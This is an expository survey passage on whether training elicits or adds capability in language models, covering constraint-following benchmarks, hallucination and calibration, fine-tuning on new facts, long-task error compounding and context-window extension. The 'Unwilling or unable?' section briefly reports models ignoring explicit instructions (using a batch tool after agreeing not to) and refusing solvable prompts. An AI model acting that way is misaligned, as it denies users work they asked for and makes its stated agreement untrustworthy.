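Real requests often combine conditions, and a model that can meet each one separately may fail to meet them together. Xu and colleagues tested this with ComplexIF, which places IFBench's constraints in conversations of four to ten user turns. Each conversation contains one to three constraints, and the final response must satisfy them all. The best of the 14 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 48.4% of the tasks. The study didn't include any GPT-6 models, so the best score today is probably higher.

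The last column of the next table shows how often each model would satisfy all three constraints in a three-constraint task if its failures were independent. This is the cube of the share of individual constraints that the model satisfied in those tasks.

| Model | One constraint | Two | Three | Three, if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.3% | 42.5% | 31.6% | 22.1% |
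| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | 27.6% | 15.3% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 16.4% | 9.8% | 4.2% | 1.9% |

Most models kept about a third of their single-constraint pass rate at three constraints, and the two Gemini models kept about half. Across the 14 models, scores were higher than they would be if models passed or failed each constraint independently, by an average of 3 points at two constraints and 6 points at three. Xu and colleagues think this is because some tasks make every constraint harder to meet, so failures cluster in those tasks and more of the others are fully correct.

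The way the researchers chose tasks may also have reduced the measured decline. For each candidate task, GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 wrote up to eight final responses, and the researchers kept the task only if at least one response satisfied every constraint. This filter ensures that contradictory constraints don't explain the low scores, but it also discards the combinations that strong models find hardest, which are probably more common among tasks with three constraints than among tasks with one. Consistent with this, models satisfied 33.4% of constraints that came alone and 40.1% of those that came in pairs. Performance may therefore fall faster than ComplexIF suggests when users combine constraints freely.

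Models satisfied constraints from the opening turn about as often as those from just before the final response, so forgetting doesn't seem to be the problem at these lengths. The kind of constraint mattered far more. In a second part of the benchmark, judges checked requirements such as keeping a persona or staying on a subject, and models met 90.6% of them, compared with 37.5% of the constraints that programs checked. Low scores on IFBench-style tests thus reflect difficulty with exact control of wording more than difficulty with ordinary requests. For example, a poem by Claude Opus 4.6 broke a rule that each sentence must begin with the last word of the previous one, because it followed a sentence ending in "sea" with one beginning with "Sea-light".

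#### Up to twelve constraints

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models with up to 12 constraints in a single prompt, using programs to check 36 types. The average share of individual constraints satisfied closely followed the formula

$$72.0\% \times 0.922^{\,k-1}$$

where $k$ is the number of constraints in the prompt. Each extra constraint therefore made every constraint slightly less likely to hold. At eight constraints, models satisfied about 41% of them individually but all eight only 5.7% of the time. The strongest model, GPT-5.5, fell below even odds of satisfying everything at seven constraints, and 12 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer.

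Vasileva describes the failures as nearly independent. The better evidence for this comes from pairs of constraints within each model, where the average correlation between failures was only 0.067. Most of the stronger correlations had a mechanical cause, such as two constraints that both depend on the number of sentences. The averages across models are also compatible with near-independence, because they pool models of very different strength. If all models satisfied 41% of constraints, independent failures would leave less than 0.1% of responses satisfying all eight, far below the actual 5.7%. If half the models satisfied 80% and the other half satisfied none, the average would be 40%, but about 8% of responses would satisfy all eight.

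On this account, constraints mostly don't interfere with one another, so a model gets better at satisfying eight at once by becoming more reliable at each, as with the steps of a long task. Asking models to plan before writing made no consistent difference. Giving them five attempts instead of one helped, but only about two-fifths as much as it would have if the attempts had been independent, because a model that failed a prompt tended to fail it again.

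How well a model follows constraints also depends on how much of the response each one covers. Goldstein and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 scored 96% when each constraint applied to a named section of a document and 71% when the constraints applied to the whole response, even though the whole-response tasks had far fewer constraints. Among tasks with ten constraints or fewer, the gap remained for all but one of the 17 models they tested. Models seem to manage many instructions more easily when they can deal with them one section at a time.

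### Unwilling or unable?

A model that writes the wrong number of sentences might be unable to keep count, or it might be able to but give the request low priority. Teaching it to count would add a new skill, while teaching it to take a sentence limit seriously would elicit a skill it already has.

Several studies suggest that models often break instructions because they prioritise other things. *ANCHOR* (2026) sorts 20,726 failures by coding agents, which are models that write and edit software with tools. In 38.2% of cases the agent showed no sign of noticing the constraint, and in 21.9% it put something else first. In only 5.2% did it appear to lack the ability to comply. These labels describe behaviour and don't establish its cause, since an agent that couldn't satisfy a constraint might never mention it. In *MultiVerse* (2026), researchers took tasks that a reference model could already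 solve and added instructions about how to behave. In 30.6% of failed attempts, the model completed the task correctly but broke an added instruction.

In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) told six older models to open files one at a time. All of them used a batch tool instead, even though Claude Sonnet 4 had agreed to the instruction every time. After Shin removed the tool, compliance rose from 0% to about 75%. The models could open single files, so lack of skill didn't cause the original failure. The increase doesn't show that they became more obedient, because Shin had removed the easiest way to disobey.

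Models also fail to attempt tasks they could do. In Vasileva's study, about half of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro's failures on solvable prompts were refusals. Claude 4.7 Opus moved from tenth place to second when its output limit rose from 4,096 tokens to 16,384. Turning on reasoning also raised Qwen3.5 27B's score on ComplexIF from 22.3% to 37.6%, with no further training.

Other failures look more like missing skill. One ComplexIF constraint requires a story of 26 sentences that begin with the letters A to Z in order. Twelve of the 14 models failed all 369 of their combined attempts, which puts their average success rate below about 1%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 4 of 31. The weaker models presumably know the alphabet but seem unable to keep track of it while telling a story.

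Partial success doesn't settle which explanation is right. Vasileva takes a high partial score as a sign that a model understood a constraint but couldn't keep to it. But a text written with no regard for a ban on one letter will still avoid that letter most of the time. Measurements inside the model are also ambiguous. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) compared how much attention models gave to the words of a constraint while solving mathematics problems. In failed responses, this attention rose sharply near the end. This is evidence against the idea that the models had just stopped attending to the constraint, but the rise may have been a result of the failure rather than its cause.

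*Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) uses a cleaner design, giving a small model the same input twice, once with the usual instruction and once with an unusual one. For example, a researcher could ask whether a film review is positive, then ask for the opposite of the true answer. A model that gives the true answer both times has the skill and is ignoring the instruction. This design works when the unusual instruction needs almost no extra skill, unlike an instruction to count sentences.

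A researcher would have to test separately whether a model can meet constraints such as writing a 200-word story that uses the word "river" exactly five times.

| What the model has to do | What a failure would suggest |
|---|---|
| Count "river" in a finished story | It can't count reliably |
| Write five sentences with "river" once in each | It can't control its own wording |
| Write the story with the rule | Any of several causes |
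| Write the story after being told that the rule matters most | The cause is not priority alone |

If the model passes the first two tests, fails the third and passes the fourth, it had the skill but gave it too little priority. If it passes the first two but fails both versions of the story, it can't yet combine the skill with writing. Running every test before and after training would show whether the priority or the ability to combine had changed. Asking for the story many times before training would also show whether the model could already combine the two some of the time, as long as a judge rejected responses that followed the rule without telling a story.

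## When a model makes fewer errors, does it know more?

The difference between what a model won't do and what it can't do also matters for facts. A model that stops giving wrong dates of birth may have learned the dates, or it may have learned to say that it doesn't know them. It may also have become better at recalling dates it partly learned in pretraining, or at checking an answer before giving it. All four changes lower the error rate, but only learning the dates adds knowledge.

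Suppose a model knows the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions and guesses the other 400, with a 10% chance of being right each time. It gets 640 right and 360 wrong. The rest of the table shows how different kinds of training might change these invented totals.

| Effect of training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 640 | 360 | 0 |
| Declines when unsure | 600 | 20 | 380 |
| Learns 100 new facts | 730 | 270 | 0 |
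| Reliably recalls 100 facts it used to get right one time in ten | 730 | 270 | 0 |
| Works out 100 answers it used to guess | 730 | 270 | 0 |

Learning to decline removes 94% of the wrong answers, although the model knows no more than before. Its accuracy falls from 64% to 60% because it no longer makes lucky guesses. The last three rows have the same totals, so counting refusals separately shows whether a model has become more cautious, but not where any extra right answers came from.

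### Right, wrong and declined

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that separates these counts. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models answer without web search, and the prompt tells them that declining is better than a wrong answer. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't get right, including those it declined or answered only partly. In the invented example, learning to decline raises the net score from 28 to 58 and cuts the hallucination rate from 100% to 5%.

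Two of Google's models come close to this example. In early 2026, Artificial Analysis, which runs the benchmark, gave Gemini 3 Pro an accuracy of 56% and a net score of 16, and Gemini 3.1 Pro an accuracy of 55% and a net score of 33. Wrong answers therefore fell from about 40% of all questions to about 22%, while right answers hardly changed. This looks like added caution without added knowledge, but it isn't a clean test of post-training, because Google may also have changed the base model.

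Knowledge and caution vary separately in current models too. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder version from October 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. It therefore answers about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of those it doesn't get right. Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. A low rate doesn't require much knowledge. MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, 1%, in an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis.

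Developers can also make a model decline less often. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the model declines less often than Mythos 5 and gives both more right and more wrong answers. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error. Mythos 5.1 would therefore seem to know more if judged only by accuracy, and to have got worse if judged only by wrong answers.

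The best models do recall more than they used to. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, the highest accuracy was 39%, about half of Fable 5.2's score on the harder version. Leaked questions probably don't explain the gain, because the 86 models tested at the launch of version 1.1 scored almost the same on public and private questions. Changes to the base models may explain part of it, as with the two Gemini models.

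### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's date of birth and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all of them wrong.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) traces factual errors such as wrong birthdays to pretraining. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't seen, but it still produces dates because it is trained to imitate text that contains them. The paper proves that a base model with well-calibrated probabilities will get at least roughly as large a share of arbitrary facts wrong as the share that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. The share seen once matters because it is a good estimate of how much the data leave out.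 *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) contains an earlier version of this result.

The result doesn't make hallucination inevitable. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise says "I don't know" never makes anything up, though it imitates human text poorly. Post-training could move a language model towards this behaviour, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring rules discourage it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. Reinforcement learning that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else creates the same incentive, because a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, while declining to answer scores 0.

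Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in each question's instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. A model whose answer has a probability $p$ of being right should then answer only if

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

which simplifies to $p > t$. A mistake costs 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. In the invented example, the model that always guesses wins by 640 points to 600 when mistakes cost nothing. At a threshold of 50%, the model that declines wins by 580 to 280.

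The argument about incentives is convincing, but it doesn't show how much of the hallucination in current models comes from scoring. Measuring this would require training copies of the same model under different scoring rules. The low hallucination rates of some current models show that developers can make models cautious even if many benchmarks reward guessing.

### Calibration

The threshold rule only works if a model's confidence is a good guide to whether it is right. A model is calibrated if, for example, it is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. Researchers usually sort answers into groups with similar confidence and calculate the expected calibration error (ECE):

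$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in group $m$, $N$ is the total number of answers, acc is the share of the group's answers that are right and conf is the group's average confidence. Suppose a model gives half its answers with 90% confidence and gets 70% of them right, and gives the other half with 60% confidence and gets 60% of them right. Its ECE is 10 percentage points.

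Base models are often well calibrated. The pretraining objective encourages this, because a consistently overconfident model could predict text better by making its probabilities less extreme. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that base models are also well calibrated about the meaning of their open-ended answers, even though pretraining only scores individual tokens.

Post-training often worsens calibration. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models on MMLU. On average, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points and expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1. Adding the chat template, the standard markers that separate a user's messages from the model's, raised accuracy by another 1.1 points and ECE by another 2.7. The table gives the combined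 effect for four of the models.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | ECE, base | ECE, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 5.7 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 4.0 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 10.3 | 24.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 6.2 | 42.1 |

The tuned models answered more questions correctly, but their confidence became a worse guide to which answers to trust. Part of the problem is that models are more confident in answers presented as their own. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues moved an answer from the model's turn to the user's, average confidence in it fell by 16 to 27 points, depending on how they asked, and calibration improved. The improvement might mean that tuned models still have useful information about their uncertainty, but any general drop in confidence would have improved calibration, because the researchers asked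 about all four options for each question and three of them were wrong.

The training method also matters. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, 2026) trained Qwen3 models on 500 questions from a common-sense benchmark, then tested them on that benchmark and a held-out one. These are the results for the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

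| Training | Accuracy, familiar benchmark | ECE | Accuracy, held-out benchmark | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 29.9 | 78.8% | 19.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 68.6% | 7.4 | 79.2% | 4.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 24.4 | 86.2% | 11.5 |

On the held-out benchmark too, supervised fine-tuning made the model better calibrated but hardly more accurate, while reinforcement learning made it more accurate but left its confidence close to 100% on most questions. If a model is always certain, its expected calibration error (ECE) equals its error rate, so ECE falls as accuracy rises even if the model has learned nothing about its own limits. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards made overconfidence worse on mathematics, where the starting models already had an ECE above 30 points.

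The good result for supervised fine-tuning is consistent with the findings on instruction tuning because the training methods differ. Yaldiz and colleagues trained the model only to output the right label, with an objective that rewards accurate probabilities. Developers of general assistants usually add preference optimisation, which rewards responses that people prefer or that reward models score highly.

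Even a well-calibrated model may not be able to decide when to decline a question. A model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence on every question is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones. Researchers measure this separation with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that supervised training on confidence improved calibration but lowered AUROC on out-of-distribution tasks from 65.7% to 61.2%, where 50% is chance. Adding reinforcement learning that rewarded good confidence estimates gave the best overall results.

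### New facts or better recall?

To find out where extra right answers come from, researchers need to know what the model could recall before fine-tuning. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked Google's base model PaLM 2-S each question with ten prompts. For each prompt they took the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples. A fact was "unknown" if all 170 attempts failed, "highly known" if the most probable answer was right under every prompt, and "maybe known" if it was right under only some. A fact was "weakly known" if the right answer appeared only in the random samples, and some of these answers were probably lucky guesses.

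They then fine-tuned the model on facts from one category at a time and tested it on other facts. The columns show what percentage of the test facts in each category it got right.

| Training facts | Highly known | Maybe known | Weakly known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 98.7 | 60.1 | 9.0 | 0.6 |
| Maybe known | 98.4 | 69.9 | 12.1 | 1.0 |
| Unknown | 95.6 | 52.9 | 6.5 | 0.6 |
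| Unknown, trained for much longer | 55.8 | 36.6 | 12.2 | 3.2 |

Training on half-known facts improved the model's recall of other half-known facts. The fine-tuning data did not include the test facts, so this is strong evidence that the model got better at recalling what it already partly knew, which is a form of elicitation. Whichever training set was used, the model answered few of the unknown test facts correctly.

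The model learned unknown facts slowly. They did little harm if the researchers stopped training when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, but after 50 passes through the data the model had forgotten many facts it used to know well. Gekhman and colleagues summarised the pattern as

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

where $k$ and $u$ are the numbers of known and unknown training facts the model had learned, as fractions of the whole training set. They also tested seven kinds of fact that they had left out of training entirely, such as a different relationship between a person and a place. The coefficients there were 3.2 and −3.0, so both the improvement in recall and the damage carried over to new topics at less than half the strength.

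In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the damage in newer models but revised the explanation. In their main experiment, they trained a small Qwen model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown ones. Accuracy stayed stable when they trained on known facts alone.

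Kaplan and colleagues trained models on facts about invented places, giving some places realistic names and others random codes. Facts about the realistically named places caused much more forgetting as their number grew, while even a million facts about the coded places caused almost none. This is good evidence that new facts interfere with similar facts stored in the model, and that the model isn't simply running out of room. It also weakens the popular explanation that training on unfamiliar answers teaches a model to bluff, because then any unfamiliar fact should do similar damage. Bluffing may still play a part, since the researchers measured errors on questions the model used to get right, not its willingness to answer questions it had never known.

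The damage is also largely avoidable. When trained with self-distillation, which penalises a model for drifting from an earlier copy of itself, the model learned nearly as many new facts and lost only about 2 points on the old ones. Fine-tuning can therefore add knowledge without making a model forget much of what it knew, and it did add knowledge of recent news events in the experiment by Raghavendra and colleagues.

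In another run, the researchers trained only the attention layers, which had learned almost no new facts in the main experiment, on 15,000 ordinary instruction examples. Recall of known facts rose from 82% to 86%, and scores on general requests also improved. The model made fewer factual errors, but it probably didn't know more.

### A hundred steps in a row

Checking can correct errors when the model has a way to work out the answer. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten attempts it answered either 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, went through the letters and found one D. But checking from memory could not have produced Kalai's birthday if the model had never learned it.

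Small error rates compound over long tasks, as in the earlier 20-step example. If a task has 100 independent steps that must all succeed, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the task $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, of the time. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes it about 90% of the time. A new skill is of little use on such a task if the model keeps making mistakes in steps it already knows how to do, so better reliability can matter just as much, whether or not it counts as a new capability.

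*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* tested models on long tasks that need no outside knowledge or planning. The researchers gave models a list of words, each with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. But by turn 15, even the best of this group, Qwen3 32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes. At a constant 99% accuracy per step, the chance would take 69 steps to fall that low, as calculated earlier.

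The model's accuracy per step had fallen during the task. To find out why, the researchers planted wrong totals in the conversation history. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, so one mistake makes others more likely. Accuracy also fell somewhat with a perfect history, which suggests that input length matters too. Earlier mistakes did not affect models that reasoned before answering. In a test of how many steps models could do in a single turn, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without written reasoning, R1 managed over 100, and GPT-5, the best model tested in 2025, managed over 2,100.

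*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine older models on tasks of up to 32 steps. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, a curve that assumes constant reliability per step fitted better than two alternatives, but other results fit that assumption less well. On a task where the model had to follow a hidden chain by calling a tool, Qwen2.5 72B succeeded 87% of the time at 8 steps and 13% at 16. Constant reliability would have given about 76% at 16 steps. Across the longer runs, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of the run to 44% in the last.

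The assumption also fails in the opposite direction when tasks differ in difficulty. Mittal reports an average reliability of 61% per step and projects 42% success at eight steps, although $0.61^8$ is about 2%. The likely reason is that the average mixes easy and hard tasks. If a model never failed on half its tasks and had 22% reliability per step on the rest, its average would be 61%, but it would succeed on at least half the tasks at any length.

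The simple formula also assumes that a model never corrects a mistake. Suppose it gets 1% of steps wrong but checks every step and corrects nine errors in ten. About 0.1% of steps then stay wrong, and its chance of completing 100 steps without an error rises from 37% to 90%. The model needs no new facts for this, but it must recognise its own mistakes, which is harder if it is overconfident in its answers.

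## How is a context window extended, and what changes inside the model?

Long tasks fill up a model's context window, because the model can only build on earlier steps that are still in its input. Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so the computation this takes grows with the square of the input's length. Developers therefore pretrain most models on sequences of a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of tokens and extend the window afterwards. They change how the model represents position, then usually train it further on longer texts. Whether this adds an ability depends on why the model couldn't use long inputs before.

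### How attention represents position

For every token, an attention head computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, it compares that token's query $q$ with the key $k$ of each earlier token and gives each pair a score,

$$s = \frac{q \cdot k}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $d$, the head dimension, is the length of each list. A softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the token receives the weighted average of the earlier tokens' values.

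This score is the same whether the two tokens are neighbours or 3,000 tokens apart. Most open models therefore use rotary position encoding (RoPE). It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and rotates the point by an angle that grows with the token's position. Pair $j$ turns by

$$\theta_j = b^{-2j/d}, \qquad j = 0, 1, \ldots, \tfrac{d}{2}-1$$

radians per token, where the base $b$ is often 10,000. Because the query and the key both rotate, only the distance $m$ between the tokens affects the score. Pair $j$ contributes

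$$A_j\cos(m\theta_j) + B_j\sin(m\theta_j)$$

where $A_j$ and $B_j$ depend on the content of the two tokens.

The pairs turn at different speeds, somewhat like the hands of a clock. With a head dimension of 128 and a base of 10,000, the fastest pair turns one radian per token and completes about 652 turns in 4,096 tokens. The slowest turns only 0.47 radians over the same distance, about a thirteenth of a circle. Over 32,768 tokens it turns 3.8 radians, so it reaches angles that never occurred when the model was trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens. The same is true of all 18 pairs, out of 64, that don't complete a full turn in 4,096 tokens. The fast pairs have already passed through every angle many times in training.

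Beyond its trained window, a model can also fail to use nearby text. In *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023) studied LLaMA models with a window of 2,048 tokens. Such a model failed to answer a question at position 3,000 even when the evidence was at position 2,900. They attribute this to the attention score, a sum of waves that can stay small at every distance that occurred in training and become enormous beyond it. In their illustration, a score curve that stayed roughly between −1 and 1 up to a distance of 2,048 passed 8,000 further out. A distant token with a score that high takes nearly all the weight in the softmax, which leaves almost none for the evidence nearby.

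### Slowing the rotations

The remedy that Chen and colleagues proposed, Position Interpolation, squeezes the new positions into the old range. To make the window $s$ times as long, it divides every position by $s$. With $s = 8$, the token at position 32,768 gets the angles that used to belong to position 4,096. This is the same as multiplying every $\theta_j$ by

$$\gamma_j = \frac{1}{s}$$

It also slows the fast pairs, which help to tell neighbouring tokens apart. Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, compare it with two refinements that avoid this. NTK-aware scaling, which first appeared in a Reddit post, slows each pair by a different amount:

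$$\gamma_j = s^{-2j/(d-2)}$$

The fastest pair keeps its speed, and the slowest pair's speed is multiplied by the full factor of $1/s$. Many developers just raise the base $b$, which has the same effect.

YaRN sorts the pairs by $r_j$, the number of full turns each one makes within the old window:

$$\gamma_j = \frac{1-\kappa_j}{s} + \kappa_j, \qquad \kappa_j = \begin{cases} 0 & r_j < 1 \\ (r_j - 1)/31 & 1 \le r_j \le 32 \\ 1 & r_j > 32 \end{cases}$$

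It also adjusts how sharply attention concentrates, because attention weights spread out as the number of tokens grows. The table gives the multipliers for the worked example, which extends the window from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens.

| Pair | Turns in the old window | Position Interpolation | NTK-aware | YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fastest) | 652 | 0.125 | 1 | 1 |
| 16 | 65 | 0.125 | 0.59 | 1 |
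| 32 | 6.5 | 0.125 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| 63 (slowest) | 0.08 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

### Steady perplexity, missing facts

Researchers often judge an extended model by its perplexity, which measures how well it predicts a text of $N$ tokens:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. On a set of books, LLaMA 7B had a perplexity of 7.2 within its window and over 1,000 at twice that length. Position Interpolation lowered perplexity to below 20 at 8,192 tokens before further training, and to 6.95 after 1,000 training steps. When Chen and colleagues trained the model on longer text without rescaling positions, perplexity was still 7.69 after 10,000 steps.

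Perplexity is an average, though, and most words are predictable from the last few sentences. Suppose that one token in a passage of 1,000 is a name the model can predict only from a fact much earlier in the text. The model gives the name a probability of 90% if it uses the fact and 0.1% if it doesn't. Missing the fact would raise the passage's perplexity only from 7.00 to 7.05.

Gelberg and colleagues applied YaRN to a model without further training and gave it texts up to twice as long as its original window. They compared the results with those from the same model when they cut off the part of the text that didn't fit. In both cases, perplexity held steady, but the model could not retrieve a fact from far back in the text. Here the extension is a surface improvement. The model accepts twice as much text, but its steady perplexity is misleading because it uses hardly any more of the text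 than before.

The cause seems to be that different attention heads rely on different pairs. Heads that attend by position, for example to the previous token, mainly use the fast pairs, which YaRN doesn't change. Heads that match content, such as a question with the passage that answers it, mainly use the slow pairs. In the worked case, an eightfold extension changes the slowest pair's angle from 0.006 to 0.001 radians for a token 50 places back, which hardly matters, but from 0.46 to 0.06 for a token 4,000 places back. Long-range attention therefore shifts to the wrong tokens, while attention to recent text stays about the same. Gelberg and colleagues argue that no rescaling can avoid this without training, because a pair that never completed a turn has to slow down by the full factor to stay within the angles seen in training.

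The comparison with cutting the text doesn't hold for every model. In another of their experiments, YaRN without training raised a small model's score on a retrieval test from 0 to 48%. In *Jet-Long*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the same method raised Qwen3 8B's average on RULER, a set of synthetic long-input tasks, from 73.1% to 78.5%, but lowered Qwen3 1.7B's from 60.9% to 53.0%. Developers also usually train a model after rescaling it, which gives it a chance to adjust to the new angles.

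More generally, a model's perplexity can stay steady on long inputs even when the model cannot use all of the text. *LLM Maybe LongLM* (Jin, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested a version of Mistral 7B in which each token attends only to the 4,096 before it. Its perplexity stayed near 9.3 on inputs of up to 16,384 tokens, yet it could not find a five-digit number outside the 4,096-token window.

### Removing the position encoding

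Gelberg and colleagues propose a method called DroPE, which removes RoPE when pretraining is nearly finished and then briefly trains the model at its original context length so that it can adjust. The model can work without RoPE because each token attends only to earlier tokens, which already gives the network information about order.

They don't recommend leaving RoPE out from the start, because models without it learn more slowly. If every token in a text were identical, such a model would spread its attention evenly, and its query and key matrices would get no training signal. Token representations start out nearly alike, so early training is close to this case.

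In the fairest test, the researchers trained several models with half a billion parameters on 16 billion tokens each. They removed RoPE from the DroPE model after 14 billion tokens, and its final perplexity matched that of the model that kept RoPE throughout. They then hid facts, each with a key, in texts twice as long as any in training. The table gives the percentage of successful trials.

| Model | Facts for several keys | Fact for one key | All facts for one key |
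|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RoPE with NTK-aware scaling | 21.1 | 19.4 | 16.5 |
| RoPE with YaRN | 17.8 | 0.5 | 14.6 |
| No position encoding from the start | 9.2 | 36.2 | 21.4 |
| DroPE | 28.0 | 41.6 | 23.3 |

The DroPE model was not trained on texts of this length, so its advantage is good evidence that RoPE was keeping the model from using a skill it had learned from shorter texts. The model had learned this skill only partly, since it still failed more than half of the trials in every column.

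The results on existing models are harder to interpret. On SmolLM, with 360 million parameters, DroPE scored 75% on the retrieval test and YaRN 48%, but only the DroPE version had additional training, on at least 30 billion tokens. On Llama 2 7B, DroPE averaged 26.1 on three long-document tasks, compared with 21.9 for NTK-aware scaling and 20.0 for the unmodified model.

### Is the ability already there after pretraining?

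Fu, Panda and colleagues (2024) hypothesise in *Data Engineering for Scaling Language Models to 128K Context* that a model mostly learns to use information at any position during pretraining, even if the training texts are only 4,000 tokens long. If so, a little further training should be enough to extend the ability to much longer inputs. They contrast this with earlier projects that trained on 400 billion tokens or more, as if the model had to learn long-context ability from scratch.

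They raised the RoPE base of Llama 2 7B, trained it on sequences of 80,000 tokens, and tested whether it could repeat a sentence hidden in a text of up to 128,000 tokens. After training on 500 million tokens, it could repeat the sentence from most places within 80,000 tokens. After 5 billion, it could also do so between 80,000 and 128,000. At 10 billion, performance beyond 80,000 began to decline. The training took about five days on eight GPUs and included no retrieval exercises. Chen and colleagues used similar amounts of training data, roughly 0.5 billion tokens for a window of 8,192 and 4.2 billion for 32,768, assuming full-length sequences.

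As with InstructGPT, a small amount of training doesn't show what the model learned. Fu and colleagues greatly improved the model's retrieval of facts by raising the share of long documents within each source from about 30% to 70%. With the original mix of lengths, the model retrieved facts poorly, although its average prediction error was almost the same. The model may have had to learn how distant passages relate, or it may only have needed enough examples to adjust to the new angles.

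The test is also easy, because the model only has to find a sentence and copy it. The extended 7B model scored slightly higher than GPT-4 Turbo on it (88.0 to 87.1), but lower on questions about whole books (27.4 to 37.4). The two models differ in many ways besides context length, but finding a sentence is clearly a small part of understanding a book.

### Extending the window without training

Methods that leave the weights unchanged provide stronger evidence for the hypothesis. Jin and colleagues' Self-Extend relies on the idea that exact position matters less for distant text. It keeps the normal positions for the nearest $w$ tokens. For everything further away, it divides positions by a group size $G$ and rounds down, so several tokens share a position that occurred in training. A model with an original window of $L$ can then handle up to

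$$(L - w)\,G + w$$

tokens. With $L = 4{,}096$, $w = 1{,}024$ and $G = 4$, that is 13,312. Self-Extend let Mistral find the five-digit number every time, at every length tested up to 24,000 tokens.

Jet-Long, from Tang and colleagues at Nvidia, sets the group size from the current length $n$ of the input:

$$G = \max\left(1, \left\lceil \frac{n}{L} \right\rceil\right)$$

Qwen3 8B has a native window of 32,768 tokens. An input of 20,000 tokens gives $G = 1$ and leaves the model unchanged, while an input of 100,000 gives $G = 4$. Jet-Long raised the model's RULER average from 73.1% to 86.7%, compared with 84.7% for Self-Extend. Four of the six lengths in that average are within the native window, where the method changes nothing, so the gains at 64,000 and 128,000 tokens must average about 40 points.

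Since the weights stay the same, the model can't have learned anything. By the criterion of accessible support, this is a very clear case of elicitation. This conclusion applies to the retrieval, tracking and question-answering tasks in RULER, and a method that also trained the model might still add capability on them.

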